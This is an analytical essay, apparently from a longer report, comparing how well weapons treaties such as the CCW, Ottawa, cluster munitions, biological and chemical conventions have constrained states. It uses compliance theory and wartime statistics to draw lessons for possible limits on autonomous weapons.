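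Most of the reported uses of incendiary weapons were by states that had not accepted Protocol III, or involved weapons or targets that it does not restrict, so the record does not show widespread violations. Well-documented cases in which a party clearly broke the protocol are hard to find, partly because it forbids so little of what armies have wanted to do.

### Attempts to close the gaps

The Israeli attacks in Gaza prompted the CCW's parties to discuss incendiary weapons in 2010, for the first time since adopting the protocol on them thirty years earlier. Governments have criticised incendiary weapons or white phosphorus at CCW meetings every year since, and dozens of states and organisations have called for a reassessment of the protocol or stronger protection for civilians.

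States have never negotiated an amendment to Protocol III, which covers incendiary weapons. The protocol had its own item on the agenda of the annual meeting in 2017 and 2018, but Russia then blocked the item's renewal, according to Human Rights Watch. In 2021 Ireland proposed informal consultations on how the protocol was working. The proposal had wide support and would not have changed the text, but it failed to win consensus, largely because Russia objected. Human Rights Watch asked the review conference of November 2026 to set aside time for the subject, but the conference never adopted an agenda.

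Human Rights Watch now wants governments to take the issue to the UN General Assembly or an independent meeting, and it favours a complete ban. An amendment within the CCW could not bind Israel, which has not accepted even the present rules. The amendment might still increase the stigma, which was the only pressure that seemed to work on Israel in 2013.

### Fragments and unexploded munitions

Protocol I bans weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. The Arms Control Association gives glass, plastic and wood as examples. No large-scale violation seems to have come to light, and one would be much easier to spot than an illegal laser, because surgeons would notice if soldiers kept arriving with glass in their wounds that X-rays missed. But the protocol has had almost nothing to prevent, since metal fragments work perfectly well and the ban is narrow.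 For example, a plastic mine that kills by blast can leave plastic in the wound without violating the protocol.

Protocol V, on unexploded munitions, governs what armies do after a war more than during it. A state must clear the territory it controls. It must also help clear its munitions from territory it does not control, "where feasible", but only once active hostilities have ended. Russia and Ukraine have both accepted the protocol, so Russia's main duty towards Ukraine will begin only when the fighting stops. Meanwhile, Ukraine received $252.4 million in international funding for mine clearance and related work in 2024, a third of the world total, according to ICBL-CMC.

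### What field reports miss

Reports from war zones are much more reliable about what exploded and where than about several facts on which legality depends, such as whether a commander gave a warning, kept a record of a minefield or had a military target in mind. According to ICBL-CMC, nobody can currently document and attribute mine use in Ukraine systematically, because investigators cannot reach the areas where armies are fighting. Armies probably lay most of their mines in those areas.

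The self-destruct standard is especially hard to check in the field because only the army that scattered the mines knows how many it used, and it has no reason to disclose the number. Suppose deminers find 50 live mines four months after an attack. That is within the limit if the army scattered 100,000, since up to 100 may still work, but it is five times the limit if the army scattered 10,000.

Investigators also tend to find the attacks that people film. Baydoun's archive depends on photographs and videos from news agencies, local media and witnesses, so it probably misses attacks on empty villages at night. Investigators could also count the same shell twice if several people film it from different places, so he and Human Rights Watch match each image to a location and a time. Most of these investigators campaign for stricter rules, which is a reason to check their legal conclusions. But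 anyone can check where a published photograph was taken by comparing it with a satellite image of the same street.

The most serious omission from field reports is restraint. If a general decides not to scatter mines over a village because the protocol forbids it, there is nothing for a photographer to record. Field reports are therefore very poor evidence of what a treaty has prevented, though they are good evidence that it has failed to prevent something. Armies' internal records would show more, but armies rarely publish them during a war.

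### Mines as a model for autonomous weapons

A soldier has to aim a blinding laser at somebody, but a soldier who lays a mine chooses a place and then leaves, and whoever comes along sets it off. The crew of a Harpy drone similarly chooses an area, and the drone attacks a radar there that the crew may never have known about. In both cases, soldiers decide to attack without knowing exactly what the weapon will hit, or when.

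Some mines have the same ambiguity that troubles negotiators on autonomous weapons. A soldier can watch the ground and detonate the MOB, a Russian mine that ICBL-CMC lists among those used in Ukraine, by command, or can fit it with a tripwire or seismic sensor so that the victim sets it off. The Ottawa Convention forbids only the second use. After an explosion, it may be hard to tell whether the soldier or the victim set off the mine.

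Armies wanted to keep their mines, as they now want to keep autonomous weapons. The mine rules also address the same problem, that nobody is there to call off the attack if a civilian approaches. They limit how long a mine works, where it can be placed and who can get near it. Governments could write similar limits for autonomous weapons, such as requiring a drone to shut down after an hour or stay inside a given area.

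The analogy fails in several ways, though, and they do not all point in the same direction:

- A mine stays where it lands, so an army can fence it off. A drone may search many square kilometres, and nobody can put a fence around that.
- Most mines respond to pressure, a tripwire or vibration, and cannot tell a soldier from a child. An autonomous weapon might learn to, which gives armies an argument for keeping it that they never had for mines.
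- A mine can kill somebody twenty years after a war. A drone usually runs out of power within hours, so it is much less likely to leave the long trail of civilian victims that turned the public against mines.
- A deminer can hold a detector over a mine to see if it contains enough metal, and read the date on its casing. The difference between an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one may be a few lines of software, which the explosion destroys.

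The last difference is the most discouraging for a treaty. Mines leave plenty of physical evidence, but it is difficult to prove that an army broke the rules on them. Violations involving autonomous weapons would probably be harder to prove.

The mine rules offer a more hopeful lesson, although the evidence is thin. India and Pakistan say they made their plastic mines detectable, which they could do in a depot in peacetime. Soldiers who have to fence and guard a minefield may be under fire, and they have strong reasons to skip the work. If the same holds for autonomous weapons, a limit that the manufacturer builds in, such as a timer that the crew cannot switch off, would be more likely to work than a rule that an officer must remember to apply during a battle. But a government that controls the software could remove the timer with an update when war begins.

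## Treaties with stronger checks or different exit rules

The CCW's record on mines may be weak because nobody checks whether armies follow its rules. If so, treaties with better checks should have better records. Exit rules might matter too, since a state that can leave quickly has less reason to obey a rule it dislikes. Four other treaties offer a rough test of both ideas: the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

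| Treaty | What members give up | Checks | Disputes | Notice to leave | Does a war extend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW (1980) | Some uses of some weapons, and all use of a few | National reports | Consultation | One year | Yes |
| Ottawa Convention (1997) | Using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines | Annual national reports | Members can vote to send a fact-finding mission | Six months | Yes |
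| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | The same for cluster munitions | Annual national reports | A members' meeting can discuss a complaint and suggest remedies | Six months | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making or storing biological weapons | None in the treaty; members later agreed to exchange information each year | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Three months | No |
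| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Developing, making, storing, transferring or using chemical weapons | Declarations, and inspections by a permanent organisation | Inspections on demand; members can suspend a violator's rights | 90 days | No |

The CCW has the longest notice period for withdrawal of the five treaties. The chemical treaty has by far the strongest inspections but one of the shortest notice periods. A state could leave it in a quarter of the time the CCW requires, even in the middle of a war. The CCW does not require a state to give a reason for leaving, but a state that leaves the biological or chemical treaty must tell the Security Council which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the Ottawa Convention requires a full explanation.

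### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of past attempts to limit weapons, reports that the Soviet Union was building a second generation of biological weapons even as it signed. The massive, secret programme continued into the 1990s.

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave inspectors no right to investigate. Other members of the treaty could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

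American compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is weak evidence that the treaty restrains governments, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before governments signed it. The Soviet Union, which still wanted the weapons, violated the treaty.

### Chemical weapons under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit declared sites and watch stocks being destroyed. By 2022 governments had destroyed 99% of the stocks they had declared, according to Scharre and Lamberth, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Some of this would have happened without the treaty, since Congress had ordered the military to destroy most of the old American stocks in 1985. But the inspectors gave each side a reason to believe that the other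 was destroying its weapons too.

Moscow's biological and chemical weapons programmes come closest to a controlled comparison, because both kinds of weapon carried an old stigma and belonged to the same state. Moscow expanded its biological weapons programme under a treaty without inspectors, but destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under a treaty with them. However, the politics had also changed. The Soviet Union was competing with the United States, whereas Russia in the 1990s was short of money and accepted American help to dispose of weapons it could hardly afford to keep safe.

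Inspectors can watch a government destroy only the weapons they know about. In March 2018, months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

Syria is the clearest case of a state that broke the treaty despite inspections. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. Inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. International investigators later blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. The OPCW had repeatedly said that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Chlorine, however,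 has many industrial uses, so Syria could legally own it, and only its use as a weapon broke the treaty.

In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN-OPCW investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can decide by vote, and they responded in 2018 by giving the OPCW the power to identify those responsible itself. In 2021, they suspended Syria's voting rights. Under a consensus rule like the CCW's, Russia or Syria could have blocked both decisions.

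The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase after the attack on Khan Shaykhun and joined Britain and France in further strikes after Douma, so Scharre and Lamberth slightly overstate the case when they write that President Assad used gas without fear of retribution. But the strikes did not threaten Assad's hold on power, and the people he was gassing could not retaliate with gas. Inspections helped to establish who was responsible, but no government was willing to impose a penalty large enough to stop him.

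### Gas in the Second World War

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but had no inspectors and let states keep their stocks. Many governments declared that the ban would lapse if an enemy used gas first. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas during the Second World War, yet they hardly used gas on the battlefield.

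Scharre and Lamberth think the main reason was that armies had learned what gas could do. In the First World War it killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and troops with protective gear mostly survived it. A country that used gas would gain little and be gassed in return. Britain did plan, if Germany invaded, to use gas against enemy-held ports where the dockworkers would have no masks.

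The exceptions fit this explanation. Japan used gas in China, which had no chemical weapons. Germany murdered millions of people in the Holocaust, many of them with gas, but held back from using it against armies that could retaliate. Fear of reprisal can make states comply with a ban even without inspections, but it protects only those who can retaliate.

### Mines destroyed under the Ottawa Convention

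Members of the Ottawa Treaty check one another mainly by reading each other's reports. They must destroy their stocks within four years of joining and clear their minefields within ten. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), 94 of the 166 members had officially finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article that cites the latest Monitor, adds that 32 members have cleared every known minefield on their territory.

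Some of those mines were probably old stock that armies would have scrapped anyway. Finland, however, destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, and it has now left the treaty because it wants the option of using mines again. Without the treaty, it would probably have kept many of the mines it destroyed, so the treaty constrained Finland even without inspectors.

Other members missed their deadlines. Greece should have destroyed its mines by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, but both still have some. Nobody has penalised either of them.

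The cluster munitions treaty has a similar record on a smaller scale. By 2022 no member had used the weapons since joining, and 29 had destroyed all their stocks, according to Scharre and Lamberth. Russia, Saudi Arabia and Syria, which had not joined, used them over the same period. Few members have fought a war in which cluster munitions would have helped much, so their compliance has not been severely tested.

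### Six departures

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Lithuania and four other neighbours of Russia then left the Ottawa Convention. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes this as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The dates for Ottawa come from the United Nations treaty record. The last column applies the CCW's one-year notice to the same departures.

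| State and treaty | Notice | Exit | Exit with one year's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | 6 September 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, Ottawa | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 27 June 2026 |
| Finland, Ottawa | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 10 July 2026 |
| Poland, Ottawa | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 20 August 2026 |

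All five states were at peace throughout, so a longer notice period would only have delayed them by six months.

The Estonian government gave its reasons in a note reprinted in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025). It said that Russia's war against Ukraine had made Estonia much less safe, that it needed "the broadest possible flexibility of action", and that mines, combined with other weapons, could help slow an invasion. In its notice, found in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland argued more bluntly that enemies could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Both governments promised to keep protecting civilians under the general law of war.

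*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers 2026) dates the change of mind to Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022, but Scharre and Lamberth note that Finland suggested as early as 2014 that it might withdraw. They also suspect that many governments joined in the calm after the Cold War because they felt they were giving up weapons they were not using. Complying with the treaty later became a greater sacrifice for these governments.

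The same five states remain parties to the CCW's amended mine protocol, which lets them lay mines inside fenced areas, something the Ottawa Convention forbids. They seem much more likely to have left the Ottawa Convention because of what it forbids than because its notice period was six months shorter.

The departures are evidence that treaties can constrain governments, though they are still not good news for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The five governments announced their plans, gave their reasons and waited out the notice period, whereas a government that felt free to ignore the ban could have remained a member and bought mines quietly. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, warns that new purchases of cluster munitions are now a threat as well.

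### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the Ottawa Convention

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Ukrainian member of parliament Fedir Venislavskyi explained at Media Center Ukraine (2025) that the waiting period for a withdrawal is paused until the war ends. President Zelensky nevertheless signed a withdrawal decree on 29 June 2025. He argued that Russia had never joined the treaty and that Ukraine needed at least parity with Russia, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*.

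On 18 July Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that the government introduced, passed and signed the law within days. The law cites Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some cases lets a state suspend a treaty after "a fundamental change of circumstances".

*Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, disputes this on the grounds that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict and that the Ottawa Convention forbids mines under any circumstances. Article 62 also covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and the convention's drafters plainly foresaw wars, since they wrote a special rule for members at war on their exit date. Ukraine could reply that nobody foresaw an invasion on this scale,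 but if that were enough, almost any large war would release the countries fighting it from the treaty.

Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that sent the UN formal objections to Ukraine's suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. At their annual meeting, the treaty's members then concluded that it does not permit suspension and called on Ukraine to keep working within it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*. They had no penalty to impose, and many of them were supporting Ukraine against Russia.

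Ukraine is therefore still legally bound, and may have to account for its mines after the war. But signs of Ukrainian mine use had been increasing even before the announcement, so the clause that kept Ukraine in the treaty has probably not prevented much mine use. The CCW's withdrawal article has a very similar clause. A party that was losing a war because it lacked autonomous drones might make the same argument as Ukraine, and the other parties could do little more than disagree.

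The clause may even encourage states to withdraw early, because a government that fears an invasion cannot withdraw once the fighting starts. Removing the clause would solve that problem, but it would also let states withdraw in wartime, when civilians most need the treaty. It is unclear which version would leave fewer mines in the ground.

### Scharre and Lamberth's survey

Scharre and Lamberth survey limits on weapons from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster munitions. They argue that a limit's success depends on how much states want it and how practical it is. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems, and military value matters most. A practical limit has clear rules that armies can follow, lets states see whether others comply, and does not need the agreement of too many countries. Earlier successes also help.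 The landmine ban, for example, probably made the cluster munitions ban easier.

Their summary table lists 44 attempts, with a word or a short phrase on the success of each. Sorted into groups, the verdicts look like this:

| Verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| At least partly successful | 29 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Short-lived | 3 |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 |
| Unknown | 3 |

The list is a poor basis for a success rate. Scharre and Lamberth do not seem to have used a formal rule for choosing cases, and many of the successes were never seriously tested. These include the bans on weapons on the moon and on nuclear weapons on the seabed, where few militaries had much reason to put them. Scharre and Lamberth also count a limit as successful when states showed restraint, whether or not the limit caused it.

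The way cases enter the list also affects the paper's conclusion that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. Three of the 44 cases are tacit understandings with no text, such as the American and Soviet restraint on neutron bombs, and all three succeeded. But historians usually notice a tacit understanding only when states hold back, so failed ones rarely get listed. The many binding treaties that states have broken in wartime are better evidence for the conclusion.

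The scores are too coarse to distinguish the four treaties compared here, which all receive the same verdict, "generally successful, with some exceptions". For the biological treaty, the exceptions include a superpower's secret weapons programme that lasted about two decades. For the landmine treaty as it stood in 2022, they included missed deadlines for destroying stocks. Such a scale could hardly have detected any effect of inspections, so the identical verdicts are little evidence that inspections make no difference.

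The CCW's own protocols are more informative. Scharre and Lamberth rate the bans on undetectable fragments and blinding lasers as successful, the rules on incendiary weapons as mixed, and the original rules on mines as unsuccessful. None of these protocols had inspectors, and all have the same exit rule, so neither inspections nor exit rules can explain the difference. Scharre and Lamberth would point out that the first two protocols ban all use while the others allow some, but the first two also cover the weapons that armies wanted least.

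### Why limits on submarines failed

The rules on submarines failed even though they were legally binding and violations were often easy to see. A warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but before sinking a merchant ship it had to give a warning and make sure the crew were safe. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only advantage, concealment, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

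German submarines mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War. They fired a warning shot, searched the ship and let the crew get off. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on any submarine that was clearly pursuing them with hostile intent, so a German captain who obeyed the law risked his own crew.

In February 1915, after Britain blockaded Germany, the German government declared that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than a thousand people. Germany limited its attacks at times in response to American protests, but in January 1917 it dropped the limits.

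Governments restated essentially the same rules in 1930 and 1936. When the Second World War began, Hitler ordered his navy to follow them, but within weeks he was allowing exceptions. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

A rule on autonomous weapons could fail for the same reason. If a treaty required an operator to approve every target, an army would have to break the rule or ground its drones when the enemy jammed its radio links. A built-in limit on flying time or area would still work without a radio link.

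### Why limits on bombing failed

The limits on bombing broke down differently. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the deliberate bombing of civilians. When war began the following year, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved to spare civilians and undefended cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany promptly bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was defended. Poland had very little ability to bomb Germany in return.

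Germany and Britain were more careful with each other. At first, both ordered their crews to bomb only military targets, although British bombers were so inaccurate that they often hit the surrounding city. On the night of 24 August 1940, several German crews got lost and bombed central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, Hitler threatened to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed.

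Inspectors would not have helped, because Britain knew where the bombs had fallen but not whether Germany had meant to drop them there. Scharre and Lamberth contrast this with gas, which was hard to use by accident and which commanders could keep locked away from the front. Borrowing an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, they argue that both sides can recognise "no gas" as a line without discussing it, whereas "some bombing" leaves each side guessing what the other will tolerate.

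Autonomous weapons seem closer to bombing in this respect. If a drone attacked an ambulance, the side that was hit would have to guess whether its enemy had ordered the attack, the software had made a mistake or somebody had entered the wrong coordinates. A complete ban on drones that attack people without an operator's approval would at least give both sides a simpler rule, although they would still have to establish whether an operator had approved the attack.

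### What five treaties can rule out

These five treaties differ in weapon, membership, decade, checks and exit rules, and with so few cases, almost any theory about what makes a treaty work will fit. Supporters of inspections can cite the destruction of chemical stocks, and sceptics can cite Syria's violations of the same treaty.

Comparing treaties by their number of known violations would be misleading, because inspectors find violations that would otherwise stay hidden. In 1985 the Biological Weapons Convention had no proven violation by a major power, even though the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Governments also decide which treaties get inspectors, and they may agree to inspections most readily when they already intend to comply, which would make inspections look more effective than they are.

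Finland's mines show that a treaty can change what an army owns without inspectors, and Syria shows that inspectors are not always enough. Ukraine shows that legally barring withdrawal during a war does not guarantee compliance. These few cases are enough to disprove sweeping claims, but not to estimate how much inspections or exit rules help on average, or how much they would help with autonomous weapons.

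The withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention come closest to isolating one cause, because the same five governments left that treaty while staying in the CCW's protocol on mines. They suggest that whether a state stays in a treaty depends more on how much it wants the weapon than on how much notice it must give before leaving. But all five border Russia and decided within a few months of one another, so their withdrawals are closer to one observation than to five independent ones.

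## Theory and statistics on obedience without enforcement

Besides comparing individual treaties, scholars have proposed theories about why governments keep promises that nobody enforces, and have compiled statistics on how armies behaved in twentieth-century wars.

### Whether states mean to comply

The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most governments intend to keep their treaties. They pointed out that no state has to accept a treaty that harms its interests, and that officials bargain over the text until it more or less suits them. After that, obeying the treaty is easier than breaking it. Officials don't have time to keep reassessing whether each treaty is still in their interest, and one who proposes breaking a treaty has to win over colleagues who assume that the rules apply.

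On this view, states often fail to comply with a treaty without having decided to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or expertise to carry it out, or economic and social changes may get in the way. Clearer rules, practical help and more openness should therefore work better than penalties, which are expensive and seldom used.

The CCW's compliance mechanism closely fits this theory, since it offers consultation, reports and experts who advise governments on request. The theory probably explains many of the missing national reports, but it is much less useful for explaining why Russian forces scattered mines from drones over Kherson.

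Chayes and Chayes call states' tendency to comply with treaties an assumption rather than a finding, because they think nobody can measure the general level of compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan, and it is hard to say how to weigh the borders it respected against the two invasions. The assumption may be useful for drafting a treaty, but a general cannot rely on it to predict whether an enemy will comply.

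### Whether treaties ask for much

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high. They argue that this is because most treaties require states to do little that they would not have done anyway.

They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears equally few mistakes in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose their treaties, so a low rate of violations may only mean that they chose easy rules, a problem known as the selection effect.

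Chayes and Chayes note that the members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Downs and his co-authors define a treaty's "depth" as the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. They model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but the deeper the agreed cut, the more each could gain by cheating. The only punishment is for the other country to raise its own tariffs again. The threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but it is plausible that deeper treaties need stronger punishments, because a punishment deters a country only if the country would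 lose at least as much from it as it would gain by cheating.

The record of nuclear arms control gives this argument some support. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, left room for their nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Later treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles made real cuts without formal penalties, which seems to count against the argument. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody knows what Moscow would have done without those treaties. That is true, but if a change in what states want can explain every deep treaty, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

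The CCW's ban on blinding lasers may have a good record because states accepted a rule they would have followed anyway. India and Pakistan had to do more to comply with the requirement that mines be detectable, if they really did modify their old plastic mines.

With enough data, researchers can try to measure the selection effect. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments generally kept a promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments abroad. In 2005, Jana von Stein adjusted for differences between governments that made the promise and those that did not, and concluded that the promise itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar countries and still found an effect. The question remained in dispute even though there is far more information on currency rules than on weapons.

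### Retaliation and the chance of detection

An army may also obey a rule because it expects the enemy to answer a breach in kind. This reciprocity works without a court or inspector, but only if the enemy notices the breach.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army gains 10 by breaking a rule on autonomous weapons and loses 30 if the enemy retaliates. If the chance of detection is *p*, and detection always leads to retaliation, the army's expected gain from breaking the rule is 10 − 30*p*, which is negative only if *p* is greater than one in three.

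| Breach | Chance of detection | Expected cost of retaliation | Expected result of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible: launching a forbidden type of drone over a city | 90% | 27 | A loss of 17 |
| Hidden: changing a software setting so that a drone attacks without approval | 10% | 3 | A gain of 7 |

At the same rate of detection, retaliation would deter the hidden breach only if it made the violator lose more than 100. Few armies could threaten a loss that large over a software setting, and even fewer could do so credibly.

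False alarms weaken the incentive to obey, because an army that obeys may suffer retaliation anyway. Suppose the enemy detects 90% of real breaches but also blames an obedient army 60% of the time, because an operator-controlled drone looks much like an autonomous one. The army's expected loss is then 18 if it obeys the rule and 17 if it breaks it, so it does slightly better by breaking it. With these numbers, the army does better by obeying only if a breach raises the chance of retaliation by more than about 33 percentage points.

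Reciprocity also requires that both sides want the bargain. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) distinguishes three situations. If neither side gains from a forbidden act, they hardly need a treaty. If only one side gains and the other cannot answer in kind, a treaty is unlikely to hold. A treaty helps most when each side would gain from its own violations but lose more from the enemy's. Two armies with similar drones might be in that position, but an army with thousands of autonomous drones has little to fear from one with none.

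### Morrow's study of twentieth-century wars

Morrow and his assistants examined the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They divided each war into pairs of enemies and judged each side's conduct on nine issues. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another.

For each case, they scored how serious and how frequent the violations were, whether the authorities had ordered or punished them, and how clearly they broke the law. Morrow then combined seriousness and frequency into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases in his main count, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% no meaningful compliance.

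Enemies tended to behave alike. They were at the same level in just over half of the comparisons, and more than one level apart in only 7%. This could reflect retaliation, but a savage war might also make both armies behave worse without either copying the other. Morrow used a statistical method designed to separate the two explanations and still found evidence of retaliation.

In a simple comparison, it made little difference whether states had ratified the relevant treaty. When Morrow adjusted for the issue, the type of government and other factors, a pattern appeared:

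- If both sides had ratified, each responded to the other's conduct 28–162% more strongly than in other cases, and full compliance was somewhat more common.
- Democracies that had ratified behaved better even if their enemy had not. Ratification alone made little difference to other governments.
- Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, partly because they carried out most of the big bombing campaigns and no treaty on bombing has ever taken effect.

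An earlier article on the same research, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), reports similar results. In war, a treaty seems to work mainly by letting each side know what to expect and what the other will punish. But when retaliation is stronger, a side is also more likely to respond to serious violations of the rules by breaking them too.

The biggest differences were between issues. Morrow's ranking, which leaves out declarations of war, closely follows how much each issue leaves to individuals:

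| Issue, from best to worst compliance | Who can commit a violation |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Only troops whose commanders issue the weapons |
| Armistices and ceasefires | Local commanders |
| Conduct at sea | Ships' captains |
| Aerial bombing | Pilots |
| Cultural property, the wounded and prisoners of war, in that order | Individual soldiers |
| Treatment of civilians | Any armed soldier |

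Central control does not always improve compliance, however, because a government that can stop its army from using a weapon can also order the whole army to use it. When individuals committed the violations, their army's overall compliance was still high in about two-thirds of cases, but when violations were state policy, compliance was low or absent in nearly three-fifths.

The good record on chemical weapons is partly a result of the coding method. If specialist histories did not mention that an army used gas, Morrow recorded full compliance, even if the army had never owned any. Many of those armies may have had no interest in using gas, so the score does not measure obedience alone.

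### Later work on the same question

*Covenants without the Sword* (2006), by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, is bleaker. It examined wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians, even when both sides had signed. States killed more civilians when they were fighting long wars of attrition or trying to conquer territory. This partly fits Morrow's results, since he found the worst compliance on the treatment of civilians, but it also suggests that ratification matters least where the most lives are at stake.

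Morrow published his study as a book, *Order within Anarchy*, in 2014. In his review, *Gaming the Laws of War*, the legal scholar Adam Chilton considers it the most comprehensive research on the subject but finds the tests hard to follow. He also doubts how well the results will apply to future conflicts. Nearly every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so ratification no longer distinguishes states that mean to obey from those that do not. Wars within countries, which Morrow left out, have also become more common than wars between countries.

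One of the book's main examples is weaker than it looks. About 4% of the Western soldiers whom Germany captured in the Second World War died in its camps, compared with 57% of the Soviet soldiers. The Western powers, unlike the Soviet Union, had ratified the treaty on prisoners. But the Nazis regarded Slavs as racially inferior and planned to let huge numbers of them starve, so Soviet ratification would very probably not have saved most of the Soviet prisoners who died.

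Morrow's theory is awkward for campaigners, who usually try to get as many states as possible to sign. Chilton argues that if a signature is valuable because it reveals what a government intends, pressing reluctant governments to sign makes it less informative. A military planner might learn more from 60 states joining an autonomous weapons protocol willingly than from 150 joining under pressure.

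Theory also predicts that an army that gains from breaking a rule will do so on the first day of the war, because waiting wastes the advantage. If the first breach comes late, it should more often come from the winning side, which has less to fear from retaliation. Chilton reports that Morrow found support for both predictions. Losing armies did comply somewhat less over a whole war, which gives some support to the common belief that desperate armies break rules. But treaty members who expect months of good behaviour before a crisis may be unprepared for violations at the start of a war.

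### Why states refuse inspectors

In the invented example, a treaty could deter hidden breaches if inspectors raised the chance of detection above one in three, but governments seldom allow such inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who checks an air base for forbidden weapons also learns where the hangars are and how many aircraft can fly, which would be useful in an attack.

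A deal therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. For example, a rival might need a 35% chance of detecting a secret change to a drone's software, while any access that gives more than a 25% chance would also show it how to jam or fool the drone. No level of access would then satisfy both governments, even if both preferred a treaty to an arms race.

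In their mathematical model, two states can always make a deal if inspections reveal only whether each is complying, however tempting it is to cheat, because a deal saves them the cost of arming. This result assumes that inspectors with enough access can detect cheating as reliably as the deal requires. That is more plausible for shipyards than for software, which an army can change after the inspectors have left.

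Iraq is the most striking of their historical cases. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

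Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build, and spies could see it in the dockyard. To check aircraft limits, inspectors would have had to visit factories to find out whether they were making airliners or bombers. Britain refused general inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

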